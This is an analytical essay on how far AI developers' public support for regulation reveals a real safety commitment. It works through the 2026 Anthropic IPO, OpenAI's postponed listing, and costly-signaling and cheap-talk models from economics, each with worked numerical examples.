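# When AI developers support regulation: costly signals, cheap talk and the capital markets

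## What does it mean for an AI developer to support regulation?

Frontier developers are companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI. Some of them have asked governments to regulate the technology they sell. Regulatory support means any voluntary act in favour of binding oversight, such as testifying, endorsing a bill, lobbying, drafting a law or spending money on political campaigns. Some observers take this support as evidence of a safety commitment, meaning a willingness to give up profit for safety. Others think almost any company in the same position would say the same things, particularly one about to sell shares.

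Events in 2026 offered evidence for both readings. On 1 June Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, filed confidentially for an initial public offering (IPO), a company's first sale of shares to the public. Days later its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for binding regulation of AI in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He argued that laws requiring companies only to disclose their safety practices were no longer enough, and that the government should have the power to block the release of a dangerous model, as aviation regulators can ground an unsafe aircraft. Amodei (2026) went further in September, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve their models' capabilities more slowly. Two months later, Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in what CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) described as the largest IPO in history.

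The other developers include both private and public companies. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, is still private. It filed preliminary IPO paperwork in June, shortly after Anthropic, but in September its chief executive, Sam Altman, ruled out a listing in 2026. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, went public in June, soon after merging with his AI company xAI, and raised $75 billion, as Ruwitch reported in *SpaceX blasts off with a record-breaking $75 billion IPO* (2026). Google, the parent of Google DeepMind, has been public since 2004 and Meta since 2012. Public companies can still need outside money. Around the start of June, for example, Google announced plans to raise $80 billion for its AI buildout.

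### How a company goes public

A company that wants to list in the United States files a registration statement, Form S-1, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal markets regulator. It can first submit a draft confidentially, so that SEC staff can ask for changes before investors and competitors see it. The main part of the S-1 is the prospectus, a legal document that describes the business, its finances and its risks to buyers of the new shares. The company must make the filing public at least 15 days before it begins a roadshow, a round of presentations to large investors. During the roadshow, the banks that run the sale (the underwriters) collect orders. The company and the underwriters then set the price, usually the evening before trading starts.

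Anthropic took longer to go public than some expected. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch*, published the day after the confidential filing, put the earliest likely date in mid-August, assuming Anthropic kept to SpaceX's timetable. The company set its price at $83 a share on 18 November, as Ruwitch reported in *Anthropic IPO raises record $81.3 billion on strong AI demand* (2026). Trading began on the Nasdaq the next day. The shares opened at $111.50, 34% above the offer price, and had slipped back to around $95 by mid-afternoon.

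The sale closed on 20 November. By then the underwriters had used an option to buy another 147 million shares, which brought the total to 1.127 billion, according to Anthropic (2026). This raised the proceeds from the better-known figure of $81.3 billion at pricing to roughly $93.5 billion. Anthropic raised another $26 billion at the same time through a private placement, a sale of shares to selected investors outside the public offering.

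Anything that raises investors' opinion of a company before it prices a share offering can bring it more money, because investors who buy at the offer price pay the company. With 1.127 billion shares on sale, each extra dollar on Anthropic's offer price was worth about $1.1 billion before fees. Investors who buy on the exchange pay other shareholders, so no statement made after pricing can change the proceeds of that sale. The company still has reasons to care about its share price, since it may sell more shares later and its employees own a good part of the stock.

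### The inference problem

Outsiders can read an essay or a draft bill, but they cannot directly observe whether a company would turn down revenue if safety required it. They have to infer this from the company's conduct, which usually has more than one explanation.

OpenAI's postponed listing is a good example. In September, Altman called it an "ill-advised moment" to go public, given everything happening with AI safety, and said he was happy to do the necessary work on safety and alignment (making AI systems behave as their developers intend) as a private company (Berkowitz and Phifer, 2026, *OpenAI delaying IPO amid AI safety concerns, Sam Altman says*). But the idea of a delay predated this explanation. In June, *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn* (Dina, 2026) described Altman as holding out for a trillion-dollar valuation. *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this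 year* (Ma, 2026) cites a *New York Times* report from the same month that gave the SpaceX listing as a top consideration. SpaceX's shares had jumped at first and then tumbled, and markets were still volatile in September.

Altman may well have had both reasons. But a company with no interest in safety could also have chosen to wait, so the delay alone is weak evidence of OpenAI's priorities. It would have been stronger evidence if investors had offered the full trillion dollars and OpenAI had turned them down.

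A second difficulty is that a company speaks to several audiences at once. Lawmakers want to know whose advice to trust when they write rules, investors are valuing the shares, customers are choosing a supplier, and staff and recruits are deciding where to work. The philosopher Sarita Rosenstock has applied signaling theory, the study of how observable acts convey hidden information, to AI companies. Rosenstock (2023) points out in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* that the same public act can mean different things to workers, competitors, consumers and regulators.

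There is some evidence that these audiences respond. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that many of Anthropic's recruits joined because the company was known for some responsible practice, and that customers and the media sometimes react similarly. Investors could respond either way. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a legal form that requires its board to weigh a social mission against shareholders' interests, and Axios suggested that this could lead some investors to value the stock lower. A call for slower development might put off investors who hear a forecast of lower revenue, or attract investors who conclude that the product must be very powerful.

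The cost of supporting regulation is hard to measure. A position that annoys shareholders may also help a company hire engineers, and an outsider who sees only the shareholders' annoyance will overestimate the cost.

### The forms of regulatory support

Some kinds of support commit a company to nothing, while others restrict what it does from the first day. Ranked from the loosest to the most binding, they are:

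1. A general call for rules. Altman's remark in September that industry and governments should work together on safety is of this kind. It named no rule that OpenAI would have to obey.
2. An endorsement of a named bill. Anthropic supported transparency bills in California (SB 53), New York (RAISE) and Illinois (SB 315). An endorsement attaches the company's name to a text that anyone can read.
3. Private lobbying. A company's staff might, for instance, meet a senator's aides and ask for a stricter testing requirement. This uses up money and goodwill. The public rarely learns what the company asked for, though, and a company can praise a bill in public while trying to weaken it in private.
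4. A drafted text. Alongside Amodei's June essay, Anthropic published a legislative proposal under which outside experts would have to test any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. The tests would cover cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could make the other dangers arrive sooner. A draft forces a company to say where it would put the thresholds. It also gives the company the first chance to put them somewhere convenient.
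5. Money. Amodei wrote that Anthropic intended to give "substantial financial backing" to the testing proposal and to a second one on job losses. Until the company spends the money, this is a pledge, a public promise that it may or may not keep.
6. Acting as if the rule already applied. In September Anthropic undertook to give independent evaluators ongoing access to the company, similar to an employee's, and called on governments to require the same of its rivals. By the end of November it had begun working with such evaluators, according to Amodei.

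The ranking is based on how tightly each act constrains the company, which is only a rough guide to its value as evidence. A company can abandon a voluntary practice next month, but if its endorsement helps to pass a strict law, it has to comply with that law, even though endorsements are near the top of the list. The value of support as evidence also depends on what the rule would require, since a company can easily support a bill that requires only what it already does.

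### Types, costly signals and cheap talk

Amodei described the June proposals and the money behind them as first steps to "signal our seriousness". In economics, "signal" has a fairly strict meaning and a few related terms.

A type is the hidden characteristic that an observer wants to learn. The simplest version has two types, companies with a safety commitment and companies without one. Two types are enough to state the problem, although in real companies commitment may be a matter of degree, and founders, directors and employees may not share it equally.

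A costly signal is an action that conveys information because it burdens one type of actor more than another. If two companies each spend a billion dollars on advertisements about safety, and the spending hurts both equally, the public can't tell from it which company takes safety more seriously. Embedded evaluators are a more promising signal. A company that follows its own safety procedures gives up some privacy by letting evaluators in, whereas a company that skips those procedures also risks the evaluators noticing and reporting it. If that extra risk is large enough relative to what the second company would gain from a good reputation, it will keep the evaluators out.

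How costly a signal must be depends partly on what Rosenstock calls fakeability, or how hard it is to send the signal without doing what it stands for. Faking is easy when evaluators see only what managers choose to show them, and harder when they can read internal messages and publish their findings without permission.

Cheap talk is a statement that is costless, unverifiable and not binding. Even an honest statement can be cheap talk if a dishonest speaker could have made it just as easily. Rosenstock argues that declarations of ethical commitment cannot signal ethical intent on their own, but only where the companies that make them also reliably behave ethically.

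Economists call an outcome separating when different types act differently, so that the act reveals the type, and pooling when they act alike, so that it reveals nothing. The events of September 2026 looked a lot like pooling. Amodei published his call for a slower pace on 12 September, and both Altman and Musk had backed it by the next day, according to The National's *OpenAI rules out 2026 IPO as Sam Altman flags AI safety risks* (2026). Their agreement is compatible with all three companies having a safety commitment, or only one, or none. An observer who wanted to tell the companies apart therefore had to look at what they did differently, such as Anthropic's unilateral decision to admit evaluators.

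### Sincerity and self-interest together

The leaders of these companies can be both sincere and self-interested, though arguments about the companies often become arguments about whether their leaders mean what they say. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, was willing to grant that Amodei's concern is genuine, but noted that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing an IPO. Amodei's strategy relies on sincerity and self-interest going together. He describes a "race to the top", in which responsible conduct attracts recruits and customers to a company, leading its rivals to copy it. If he is right, Anthropic should profit from its reputation for safety, so evidence that it does cannot show that the concern is insincere.

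Rosenstock gives another reason to set motives aside. If a signal's meaning depends on the sender's intention, anyone who doubts the signal is accusing the sender of bad faith. It is more useful to ask how much an act should change an observer's beliefs.

An observer who sees a company act can use Bayes' rule to update the odds that the company is committed to safety. The new odds equal the earlier odds multiplied by the chance that a committed company would act this way, divided by the chance that an uncommitted one would.

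Suppose an observer thinks a company is 50% likely to be committed to safety, and that 90% of committed companies and 80% of uncommitted ones would call for regulation in general terms. The ratio of those percentages is 1.125, so a general call raises the observer's estimate to about 53%, even if the company is sincere. Now suppose that 60% of committed companies would take some more demanding step, but only 10% of uncommitted ones would. The ratio is 6, and the step raises the estimate from 50% to about 86%. These percentages are invented, and nobody has good estimates of the real ones. Most disputes about regulatory support are really about what share of uncommitted companies would have done the same thing.

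The answer can also go out of date, because a company's type may change. *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (NPR, 2026) reports that each of Anthropic's seven co-founders now holds a stake worth more than $20 billion, and that its 5,300 employees together hold an estimated $232 billion. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that if the company makes safety decisions that hurt profits, the share price will react and investors will have reason to exert pressure. The company's own rules may do little to limit that pressure. Experts interviewed for *Anthropic IPO tests AI safety promises as profits loom* (Ortutay, 2026) thought its governance arrangements left it wide leeway in deciding how to measure its benefit to society. Amodei said on the first day of trading that Anthropic would not bend to business or political pressure, but until then the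 company had made its decisions without a public share price to reflect their cost.

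## When does a costly action reveal a safety commitment?

The standard economic account of costly signals began with job applicants. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) describes an employer who cannot tell before hiring which applicants will be productive, but can see how much education each has. Spence asked when the employer could learn something about applicants' productivity from their education, even if studying did nothing to make them better at the job.

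Spence's model has two groups of workers, one worth 1 per worker to the employer and the other worth 2. An amount y of education costs the more productive workers y/2 in money, time and effort, and costs the others y, because they find studying harder. Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone who has at least a threshold amount, y*, and 1 to everyone else. Workers will then choose either no education or exactly y*, because any other amount costs more and earns nothing extra. The less productive workers will choose none if 2 − y* is less than 1, that is, if y* is above 1. The more productive workers will choose y* if 2 − y*/2 is more than 1, that is, if y* is below 2. Any threshold between 1 and 2 therefore separates the two groups. The employer later sees how the new workers perform and has no reason to change the threshold. Spence calls this an equilibrium because the applicants' choices keep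 confirming the employer's beliefs, which led to those choices.

The result depends on the difference between the two groups' costs. If education cost everyone y, all applicants would make the same decision and the employer would learn nothing, however expensive education was. A signal of safety commitment must likewise cost an uncommitted company more than a committed one.

Even a difference in costs isn't always enough for a signal to work. Spence gives the example of education that comes only in amounts of 1 or 3. Less productive workers would also find one unit worth getting, while three units would not be worthwhile even for more productive workers. An AI company can face a similar problem because it can endorse only the bills that someone has written. If those bills are all either very weak or ruinous, even a committed company has no good way to distinguish itself from an uncommitted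 one.

The same model also has equilibria in which everyone gets an education and the employer learns nothing from it. Suppose half the applicants are in each group, and the employer pays 1.5 to those who reach the threshold and 1 to those who don't. If the threshold is below 0.5, both groups will reach it. The threshold can last indefinitely, because applicants who ignored it would look unproductive. Published safety policies may work this way when every large developer has one.

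### A worked example: endorsing a strict law

Suppose a legislature is considering a strict bill on testing AI models. Endorsing it costs a committed company 2 and an uncommitted company 6. Both would have to do the paperwork, but the uncommitted company would also have to run tests it would otherwise skip and hold back models that failed them.

Observers initially think there is a 50% chance that the company is committed to safety. A reputation for commitment is worth B to the company, multiplied by the probability observers assign to that commitment. Observers take silence as a sign that a company is uncommitted. The outcome depends on B.

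At B = 4, the uncommitted company stays silent because it would pay 6 to gain 4, even if its endorsement convinced everyone. The committed company pays 2 to gain 4, so it endorses the bill. Observers who see an endorsement can therefore be sure that the company is committed.

At B = 7, an uncommitted company would gain by passing as committed, since endorsing the bill costs 6 and being thought committed is worth 7. But if uncommitted companies always endorsed, observers would learn nothing from an endorsement. They would still put the probability that an endorser is committed at one half, so endorsing would be worth only 3.5. In equilibrium, uncommitted companies endorse just often enough that the expected gain equals the cost, which happens when 7 times this probability equals 6. The probability is then 6/7, which means six committed endorsers for every uncommitted one. Since the two types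 are equally common and committed companies always endorse, an uncommitted company endorses with probability 1/6.

At B = 14, both companies can endorse the bill. Observers' belief stays at one half, but that belief is now worth 7, more than the uncommitted company's cost of 6.

The table also includes B = 9. The committed company endorses the bill in every row.

| Value of a certain reputation (B) | How often the uncommitted company endorses | Likelihood ratio | Belief after an endorsement |
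|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Never | Unlimited | 100% |
| 7 | One time in six | 6 | 86% |
| 9 | One time in two | 2 | 67% |
| 14 | Always | 1 | 50% |

A coming share sale could move a company down the table even if the bill and the cost of complying with it stay the same. If investors will pay more for shares in a company they think is committed to safety, B rises before the sale. An endorsement that would have been strong evidence of commitment a year earlier may then be worthless, even if the company is just as committed as before.

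But if investors value a committed company less, a sale lowers B and makes an endorsement better evidence, although if B fell below 2, even the committed company would stay silent. So before discounting an endorsement because of its timing, an observer needs some idea of whether investors reward or punish a reputation for safety.

The costs of 2 and 6 also apply only if the endorsement decides whether the bill becomes law. If it raises the chance of passage by only ten percentage points, the expected costs fall to 0.2 and 0.6, and endorsing is worthwhile for both companies even at B = 4. An endorsement therefore costs a company little when the bill is sure to fail or would pass anyway.

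Observers' initial trust also matters. If they start out 50% confident that the company is committed, an endorsement becomes completely uninformative once B reaches 12. If they start out 80% confident, this happens at 7.5, because an uncommitted company gains more from imitating committed ones when initial trust is higher.

A stricter bill can make endorsements informative again. At B = 14, only the committed company would endorse a bill that cost it 6 and the uncommitted company 18. When companies have more to gain from a good reputation, observers should ask for more demanding evidence.

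### Likelihood ratios and repeated acts

Bayes' rule multiplies an observer's earlier odds by the likelihood ratio in the table. At B = 7, that ratio is 1 divided by 1/6, or 6. A skeptic who started at 20% when most people started at 50% could use the same ratio. The skeptic's odds would rise from 1:4 to 6:4, which is a probability of 60%.

When a company does several things that look responsible, the ratios can be multiplied only if each action would be just as surprising from an uncommitted company that had already taken the earlier ones. Two endorsements with a ratio of 6 each would then give 36 and raise an even prior to about 97%. If every company that endorses one bill goes on to endorse the other, the second endorsement adds no evidence and the belief should stay at 86%. If all of the committed companies but only half of the uncommitted ones would go on to endorse the second bill,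 the second ratio is 2, the combined ratio is 12, and the belief rises to about 92%.

Companies' acts of support often come in clusters. Amodei's June essay, the draft law and the promise of money look like parts of a single decision, and an observer who counted them as three independent pieces of evidence would be far too confident. The three state transparency bills that Anthropic endorsed also shared a theme, so a company comfortable with one was probably comfortable with the others. Support for a quite different kind of law would be more informative.

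### Tying hands and sinking costs

Spence's job applicants signal their present abilities, whereas AI developers often need to convince people about their future conduct, for instance that they will hold back a dangerous model. Governments also need to make their intentions credible when they threaten or reassure each other. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two ways leaders can do this. They can sink costs by doing something expensive in advance, such as mobilizing troops. They can also tie their hands by creating a penalty that they will suffer only if they fail to follow through, such as the anger of voters who heard the promise.

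A developer that builds an expensive testing laboratory has sunk a cost, because the money is gone whether or not it keeps its promises. A developer that publicly promises to withhold any model that fails a test has tied its hands, at least if customers, employees or regulators would punish it for breaking its word. Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, describes this as the difference between signaling and commitment. (She uses "commitment" to mean a binding promise, not a willingness to give up profit for safety.) The laboratory may show what the company cares about now, while the promise can also change its later incentives.

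Tied hands fit Spence's condition well. Only companies that break their promise face the penalty, so the promise costs less for companies that intend to keep it. But someone has to notice when a company breaks its promise. In *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage writes that before outsiders could trust a developer, they would need high confidence that its statements about risks and safeguards were complete and accurate. That confidence is hard to provide because the evidence may also expose trade secrets or weaken security. One of his suggestions is to pay whistleblowers who report false claims, as the SEC already does for financial fraud. Such rewards would make lying more expensive without adding much to an honest company's costs.

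Sunk costs are harder to interpret because both types may have to pay the same amount. They can still separate the types if a committed company gains more from being trusted and so will pay more for it. The worked example excluded this possibility by giving both companies the same B. Patell and Guest (2026) analyze the opposite case in *Demonstrating Restraint*, where they ask how the United States could reassure its rivals that it would never use powerful AI to threaten their survival. An aggressive state would gain more from being trusted than a peaceful one, because it could wait until it was strong enough and then attack. It would therefore pay any sunk cost that a peaceful state would.

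An AI developer could be in a similar position if being trusted brought it lighter oversight. An uncommitted company would benefit more from that freedom than a committed one, and might spend at least as much to get it. A large donation to safety research would then be poor evidence of commitment to safety, even if it were a financial sacrifice.

Patell and Guest also find problems with tied hands. The penalty for breaking a commitment has to outweigh whatever the actor could later gain by breaking it, and powerful AI might make that gain enormous. They also point out that a state's intentions can change after it has sent an honest signal. The same is true of a company that replaces its management. But the comparison between states and companies is limited, because a state that dominated the world might answer to no one, whereas even a very rich company normally remains subject to courts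 and governments.

### Four kinds of costly signal

Fearon's two mechanisms differ in when the sender incurs the cost and in whether the cost depends on what the sender does later. In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2020), Quek pointed out that these distinctions allow four combinations, and named the missing two installment costs and reducible costs. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University applied all four to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023).

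| Mechanism | When the sender pays | Does the cost depend on later conduct? | CSET's examples for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | Yes | Public commitments to test and evaluate models |
| Sunk costs | Now | No | Large investments in testing facilities |
| Installment costs | Later | No | Continuing verification of AI systems |
| Reducible costs | Now | Yes | Investment in more interpretable models |

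Reducible costs are the least familiar of these. The sender pays in advance but recovers some of the money by following through. In Quek's example, a government builds bomb shelters during a crisis. The shelters are expensive, but they reduce the cost of a war, so the threat to fight becomes more believable. Similarly, a developer that invests early in interpretable models, whose internal workings people can understand, might recover part of the cost if it later has to demonstrate that its models are safe.

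Most real actions combine several mechanisms. When the United States builds a nuclear base to show that it will defend an ally, construction is a sunk cost and maintenance is an installment cost. Support for regulation can also be hard to classify. CSET lists licensing and registration requirements under sunk costs, but a company that must renew its license and pass new inspections every year also incurs installment costs.

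Quek also tested how 1,707 American adults, recruited online in December 2017, reacted to the four kinds of signal. They read about a country that threatened war over territory. Each participant saw one kind of signal, with a cost of 0, 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale, and then rated how likely the country was to carry out its threat. A cost of 10 made the threat more credible under all four mechanisms. A cost of 2 did so only when it was reducible.

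The experiment measured whether people believe costly signals, not whether they should. In the sunk-cost version, participants learned how much the country had spent, but not whether a bluffing country would have spent as much. They seem to have found high spending persuasive by itself. If legislators and investors react the same way, a company that isn't committed to safety could persuade them that it is by spending a lot.

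### The releases of GPT-4 and Claude

CSET also looked at how companies released large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT and Claude. The case study covers events in 2022 and 2023, when the industry was much smaller. Helen Toner, a co-author, was on OpenAI's board at the time.

In March 2023, OpenAI published a system card describing GPT-4's risks and the company's efforts to reduce them. Researchers received it well, but CSET thought it did less to convince a wider audience that OpenAI took safety seriously. The launch of ChatGPT four months earlier had overshadowed the card, and the chatbot's success had led competitors to speed up or bypass their internal reviews. Google, for instance, created a "green lane" to release products faster. OpenAI had meant ChatGPT to be a fairly inconspicuous research preview and did not intend its launch to send a message about safety.

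Anthropic, by contrast, held Claude back until another company had released a similarly capable product. CSET classified the revenue Anthropic risked losing as an installment cost and concluded that the delay had made its safety commitment more credible. According to Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT*, Amodei has since described a larger sacrifice, saying the decision lost Anthropic the lead in consumer AI.

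If Amodei is right, the delay was very expensive. Whether it is evidence of commitment also depends on what an uncommitted company would have done in Anthropic's place. Before ChatGPT, nobody knew how large the market for chatbots would be, so a company with no interest in safety might have expected to lose little by waiting. A young company might also have waited because it wasn't ready to serve millions of users. But few people outside the industry were watching Anthropic in 2022, so it had much less to gain from looking responsible than it would have just before a share sale. That makes the delay harder to dismiss as a performance.

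CSET went further and inferred that Anthropic had held back to promote industry norms, rather than to win a larger market share later. The delay alone can't establish that motive. Other things developers have given up since then raise the same problem of comparison.

### When companies also differ in market position

The two companies in the worked example differed only in their commitment to safety. Real developers also differ in size, the products they sell and how much of a proposed law they already obey. *Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) studies signaling by people who differ in two ways. One is their "natural action", which is what they would do if nobody were drawing conclusions from it. The other is their "gaming ability", which is how easily they can do more to make a better impression. Observers usually care about the natural action, but they see only what people actually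 do, which depends on both.

For an AI developer, the natural action is the amount of regulation it would support if it had no reputation to gain. The developer's gaming ability depends partly on its market position, because a large company with lawyers and a testing team can comply with most new rules more cheaply than a startup can.

Suppose that endorsing a bill costs a large company 1 if it is committed to safety and 2 if it is not. A small company would have to build everything from scratch, so endorsing the bill costs it 6 if it is committed and 9 if it is not. Among companies of the same size, endorsing always costs the uncommitted one more, as Spence's condition requires. But it costs a large uncommitted company less than a small committed one.

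If the four kinds of company are equally common and B is 7.5, there is an equilibrium in which small companies stay silent, large committed companies always endorse the bill, and large uncommitted companies endorse it half the time. Two-thirds of the endorsers are then committed, compared with 40% of the silent companies. That difference of about 27 percentage points is worth 2, exactly what endorsing costs a large uncommitted company. An endorsement therefore proves that a company is large but is only some evidence that it is committed. Silence is weak evidence that a company is uncommitted, because many silent companies can't afford the rules.

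Raising the stakes makes the problem worse. In the corresponding equilibrium at B = 20, the large uncommitted company endorses about four times in five. The probability that observers assign to a company being committed falls to about 55% if it endorses and rises to about 45% if it stays silent. Observers can still be certain that every endorser is large. Frankel and Kartik find the same pattern in their more general model, where people's actions reveal more about their gaming ability and less about their natural actions as the stakes rise.

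They also show that adding observers can leave the existing ones less informed. Suppose legislators can tell companies apart by which bills the companies endorse, and investors then begin to watch the same endorsements. Companies now have a second reason to endorse bills, so legislators may learn less from endorsements than before, even though their own dealings with the companies haven't changed.

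In a follow-up paper, *Improving Information*, Frankel and Kartik define gaming ability broadly to include willingness to cheat and the private gain from making a good impression. That gain may be unusually large for a company about to price its shares. A large company may also profit from a law that burdens its smaller rivals more, in which case endorsing the law is a net gain.

An observer can reduce the muddle by comparing companies in similar positions. If two large developers have similar products and compliance teams but only one supports a bill, market position is less likely to explain the difference than it would be between a large developer and a startup. A company's actions before it had much to gain are also useful evidence, because they are probably closer to its natural action. An endorsement is better evidence when the bill would restrict something that the company in particular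 depends on, such as its best-selling product, because the company's size then does little to reduce the cost of complying.

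## Can statements that cost nothing be informative?

Cheap talk, such as a general call for AI regulation, can still be informative because a listener who acts on a false belief may do something that also hurts the speaker.

*Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) shows how a statement that costs nothing can be informative, using the example of a job applicant, Sally. An employer has a demanding job and an easy one, and doesn't know whether Sally's ability is high or low. If it is high, she values the demanding job at 2 and the easy one at 0, because the easy one would bore her. If it is low, she values the demanding job at 0, because it would overwhelm her, and the easy one at 1. Sally has no reason to lie about her ability, so the employer can ask her and doesn't need a costly signal.

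If the demanding job paid better, so that Sally would value it at 2 even with low ability, she would claim high ability whatever the truth, and the employer should ignore her claim. *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* (2025) proves the same result in a model of conflict. It also shows that the messages become partly informative again if sending them costs one type of speaker even slightly more than another.

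A developer that talks only to lawmakers is often like Sally when she wants the better-paid job. It would like lawmakers to think it is committed to safety, whether or not it is.

### How vague a biased speaker has to be

Some speakers fall between these extremes and would like to exaggerate, but only a little. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, studied a speaker who knows a number and a listener who acts on what the speaker says about it. They found that when the two want different things, the speaker can credibly reveal only which of several ranges the number falls in. The closer their interests are, the more informative the talk can be.

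Suppose a company's safety practices have a score between 0 and 1, with every score equally likely. Lawmakers want to trust the company exactly as much as its score deserves. The company wants 0.1 more trust than it deserves, but no more than that, because lawmakers who badly overrated it would give it responsibilities it couldn't handle. If lawmakers took precise claims literally, a company at 0.5 would claim 0.6. Lawmakers would learn to subtract 0.1, the company would then claim 0.7, and so on, so no precise claim can be credible.

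A vaguer claim can be informative. Suppose the company says either "weak", which everyone understands to mean below 0.3, or "strong", meaning above 0.3. Lawmakers then set their trust at the average for that range, which is 0.15 for "weak" and 0.65 for "strong". A company at 0.2 wants trust of 0.3, which is closer to 0.15 than to 0.65, so it says "weak". A company at exactly 0.3 wants 0.4, which is halfway between the two responses, so it is indifferent between saying "weak" and "strong".

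Wolitzky's *Lecture 4* (2024) gives the general condition for this version of the model: each range must be wider than the one below it by four times the bias (the extra trust the company wants). With a bias of 0.05, the company can credibly distinguish three ranges, divided at about 0.13 and 0.47. If the bias is 0.25 or more, the company can't convey anything.

A vague statement may therefore be the most precise statement listeners could believe. The ranges also get narrower toward the bottom of the scale, so lawmakers learn more from an admission of weak practices than from a claim of strong ones.

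People may still ignore cheap talk. If lawmakers ignored everything companies said, companies would have no reason to choose their words carefully, so lawmakers would be right to ignore them. Economists call this a babbling equilibrium, and every cheap-talk model has one. Farrell and Rabin think it is an absurd prediction when the speaker has no reason to lie. They think people start with the ordinary meaning of a statement and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it.

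### Adding a second audience

When a company speaks in public, lawmakers and investors hear the same words. Farrell and Gibbons (1989), in *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences*, asked whether a second audience makes a speaker more believable or less.

In the model, the world is in one of two states, and only the speaker knows which. Each audience chooses between two actions, one of which suits state 1 and the other state 2. An audience's payoff depends only on the state and its own action. The speaker's payoff is the sum of what it gets from each audience.

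The speaker gets v1 from the first audience if that audience knows the state is 1, and v2 if it knows the state is 2. The corresponding payoffs from the second audience are w1 and w2. An audience that believes the wrong state gives the speaker 0, so a negative payoff means the speaker would rather deceive that audience in that state.

Talking privately to the first audience, the speaker will be honest if v1 and v2 are both positive. The same goes for w1 and w2 with the second audience. In public, the speaker has to tell both audiences the same thing. The truth then earns v1 + w1 in state 1 and v2 + w2 in state 2, while a lie that both audiences believe earns 0. Public claims can therefore be credible if and only if

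v1 + w1 ≥ 0 and v2 + w2 ≥ 0.

A speaker that would be honest with each audience in private will also be honest in public, because it gains from honesty with both. Farrell and Gibbons also describe a company that would be honest with investors in private but would always tell a potential rival that the market is unattractive. If investors matter more to the company, their presence keeps its public statements honest, and the rival can learn from what it says (one-sided discipline). If the rival matters more, investors can no longer rely on the company's public statements (subversion).

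In mutual discipline, neither audience can believe what the speaker says in private, but both can believe what it says to them together. For example, a company wants bond-rating agencies to think its profits are high and a union to think they are low. Each has reason to doubt what the company says privately, but when the company addresses both at once, a lie that helps it with one hurts it with the other.

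### Lawmakers and investors

The model fits a developer that makes public claims about its safety practices, which are strong in state 1 and weak in state 2. With lawmakers, v1 = 3 and v2 = −2, so in either state the company wants them to think its practices are strong. Lawmakers therefore can't rely on what it tells them in private.

Suppose investors think strong safety practices mean slow growth, with w1 = −1 and w2 = 3. The company would then like investors to think its practices are weak. Both sums are positive (2 and 1), so its public claims are credible. A weak company that claimed to be strong would gain 2 with lawmakers but lose 3 with investors.

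If investors instead reward a reputation for safety, with w1 = 2 and w2 = −2, the sums are 5 and −4. A weak company gains with both audiences by claiming to be strong, so neither audience learns anything from the claim.

A company might also want investors to know the truth. If it plans to grow slowly, for example, it may prefer patient shareholders who won't try to replace its managers. The last two rows of the table cover this case.

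| What the company wants investors to believe | w1 | w2 | Sum in state 1 | Sum in state 2 | Are public claims credible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its practices are weak | −1 | 3 | 2 | 1 | Yes (mutual discipline) |
| Its practices are strong | 2 | −2 | 5 | −4 | No |
| The truth, which matters a lot if practices are weak | 1 | 4 | 4 | 2 | Yes (one-sided discipline) |
| The truth, which matters only a little | 1 | 1 | 4 | −1 | No (subversion) |

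The company's statement and the lawmakers are the same in every row. Whether the statement is credible depends on what investors want to hear and how strongly they feel about it.

A share sale makes investors more important to the company. Suppose it multiplies both investor payoffs in the first row by the same factor. Public claims are credible if the factor is between two-thirds and 3. Below two-thirds, investors matter so little that a weak company will boast to lawmakers. Above 3, even a strong company will play down its safety work to protect the share price. In the second row, no factor makes the claims credible, because lawmakers and investors reward the same false claim.

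As with endorsements, a coming IPO can therefore make a company's statements either more believable or less. Finding out what developers have told investors, and how investors reacted, requires evidence that the model doesn't provide.

### When a company would rather be unclear

Even a company that could make credible claims may prefer to say nothing. Suppose that, in the first row, lawmakers assume a company has strong practices until they hear otherwise, while investors assume it has weak ones. If the company says nothing to change either assumption, it gets 3 from lawmakers with no penalty from investors when its practices are strong, and 3 from investors with no penalty from lawmakers when they are weak. It would get only 2 or 1 by making honest public claims.

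Farrell and Gibbons show that being able to speak credibly in public can leave a company worse off only if its two audiences start with different assumptions. So an observer shouldn't conclude from a company's vagueness alone that it has something to hide from lawmakers. A company with excellent practices might also say that safety and growth go together and let each audience focus on the part it prefers.

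Private speech can be more or less credible than public speech. When a draft bill circulates confidentially in Congress, as Anthropic's did before it leaked, investors cannot see it, so it loses whatever discipline they would have provided. Privacy helps when a second audience would make the speaker less credible, which Farrell and Gibbons call subversion. Their example is treaty negotiations, in which statesmen who had to say everything in public might only posture for their voters.

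Later models differ on whether private messages can achieve more than public ones. McLean (2008), in *A Cheap Talk Game with Multiple Audiences*, allowed for three types of speaker and found cases where each audience could learn something in private but neither could in public, which can't happen with only two types. *Going Public* (2026) finds that in a model of collective decisions, private messages can't achieve any outcome that public ones can't.

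*How to Talk to Multiple Audiences* (Goltsman and Pavlov, 2008) combines the two-audience problem with Crawford and Sobel's continuous scale. A speaker that cares equally about both audiences behaves in public as if it faced one listener with the average of their biases. Suppose a company wants lawmakers to rate its safety 0.3 too high and investors to rate it 0.3 too low. Each bias is above 0.25, so the company can't tell either audience anything in private. But the biases average zero, so it can reveal its exact score in public, because exaggerating would gain it less with lawmakers than it would lose with investors. If the company wanted both audiences to rate it 0.3 too high, the average would be 0.3 and it couldn't tell them anything in public either.

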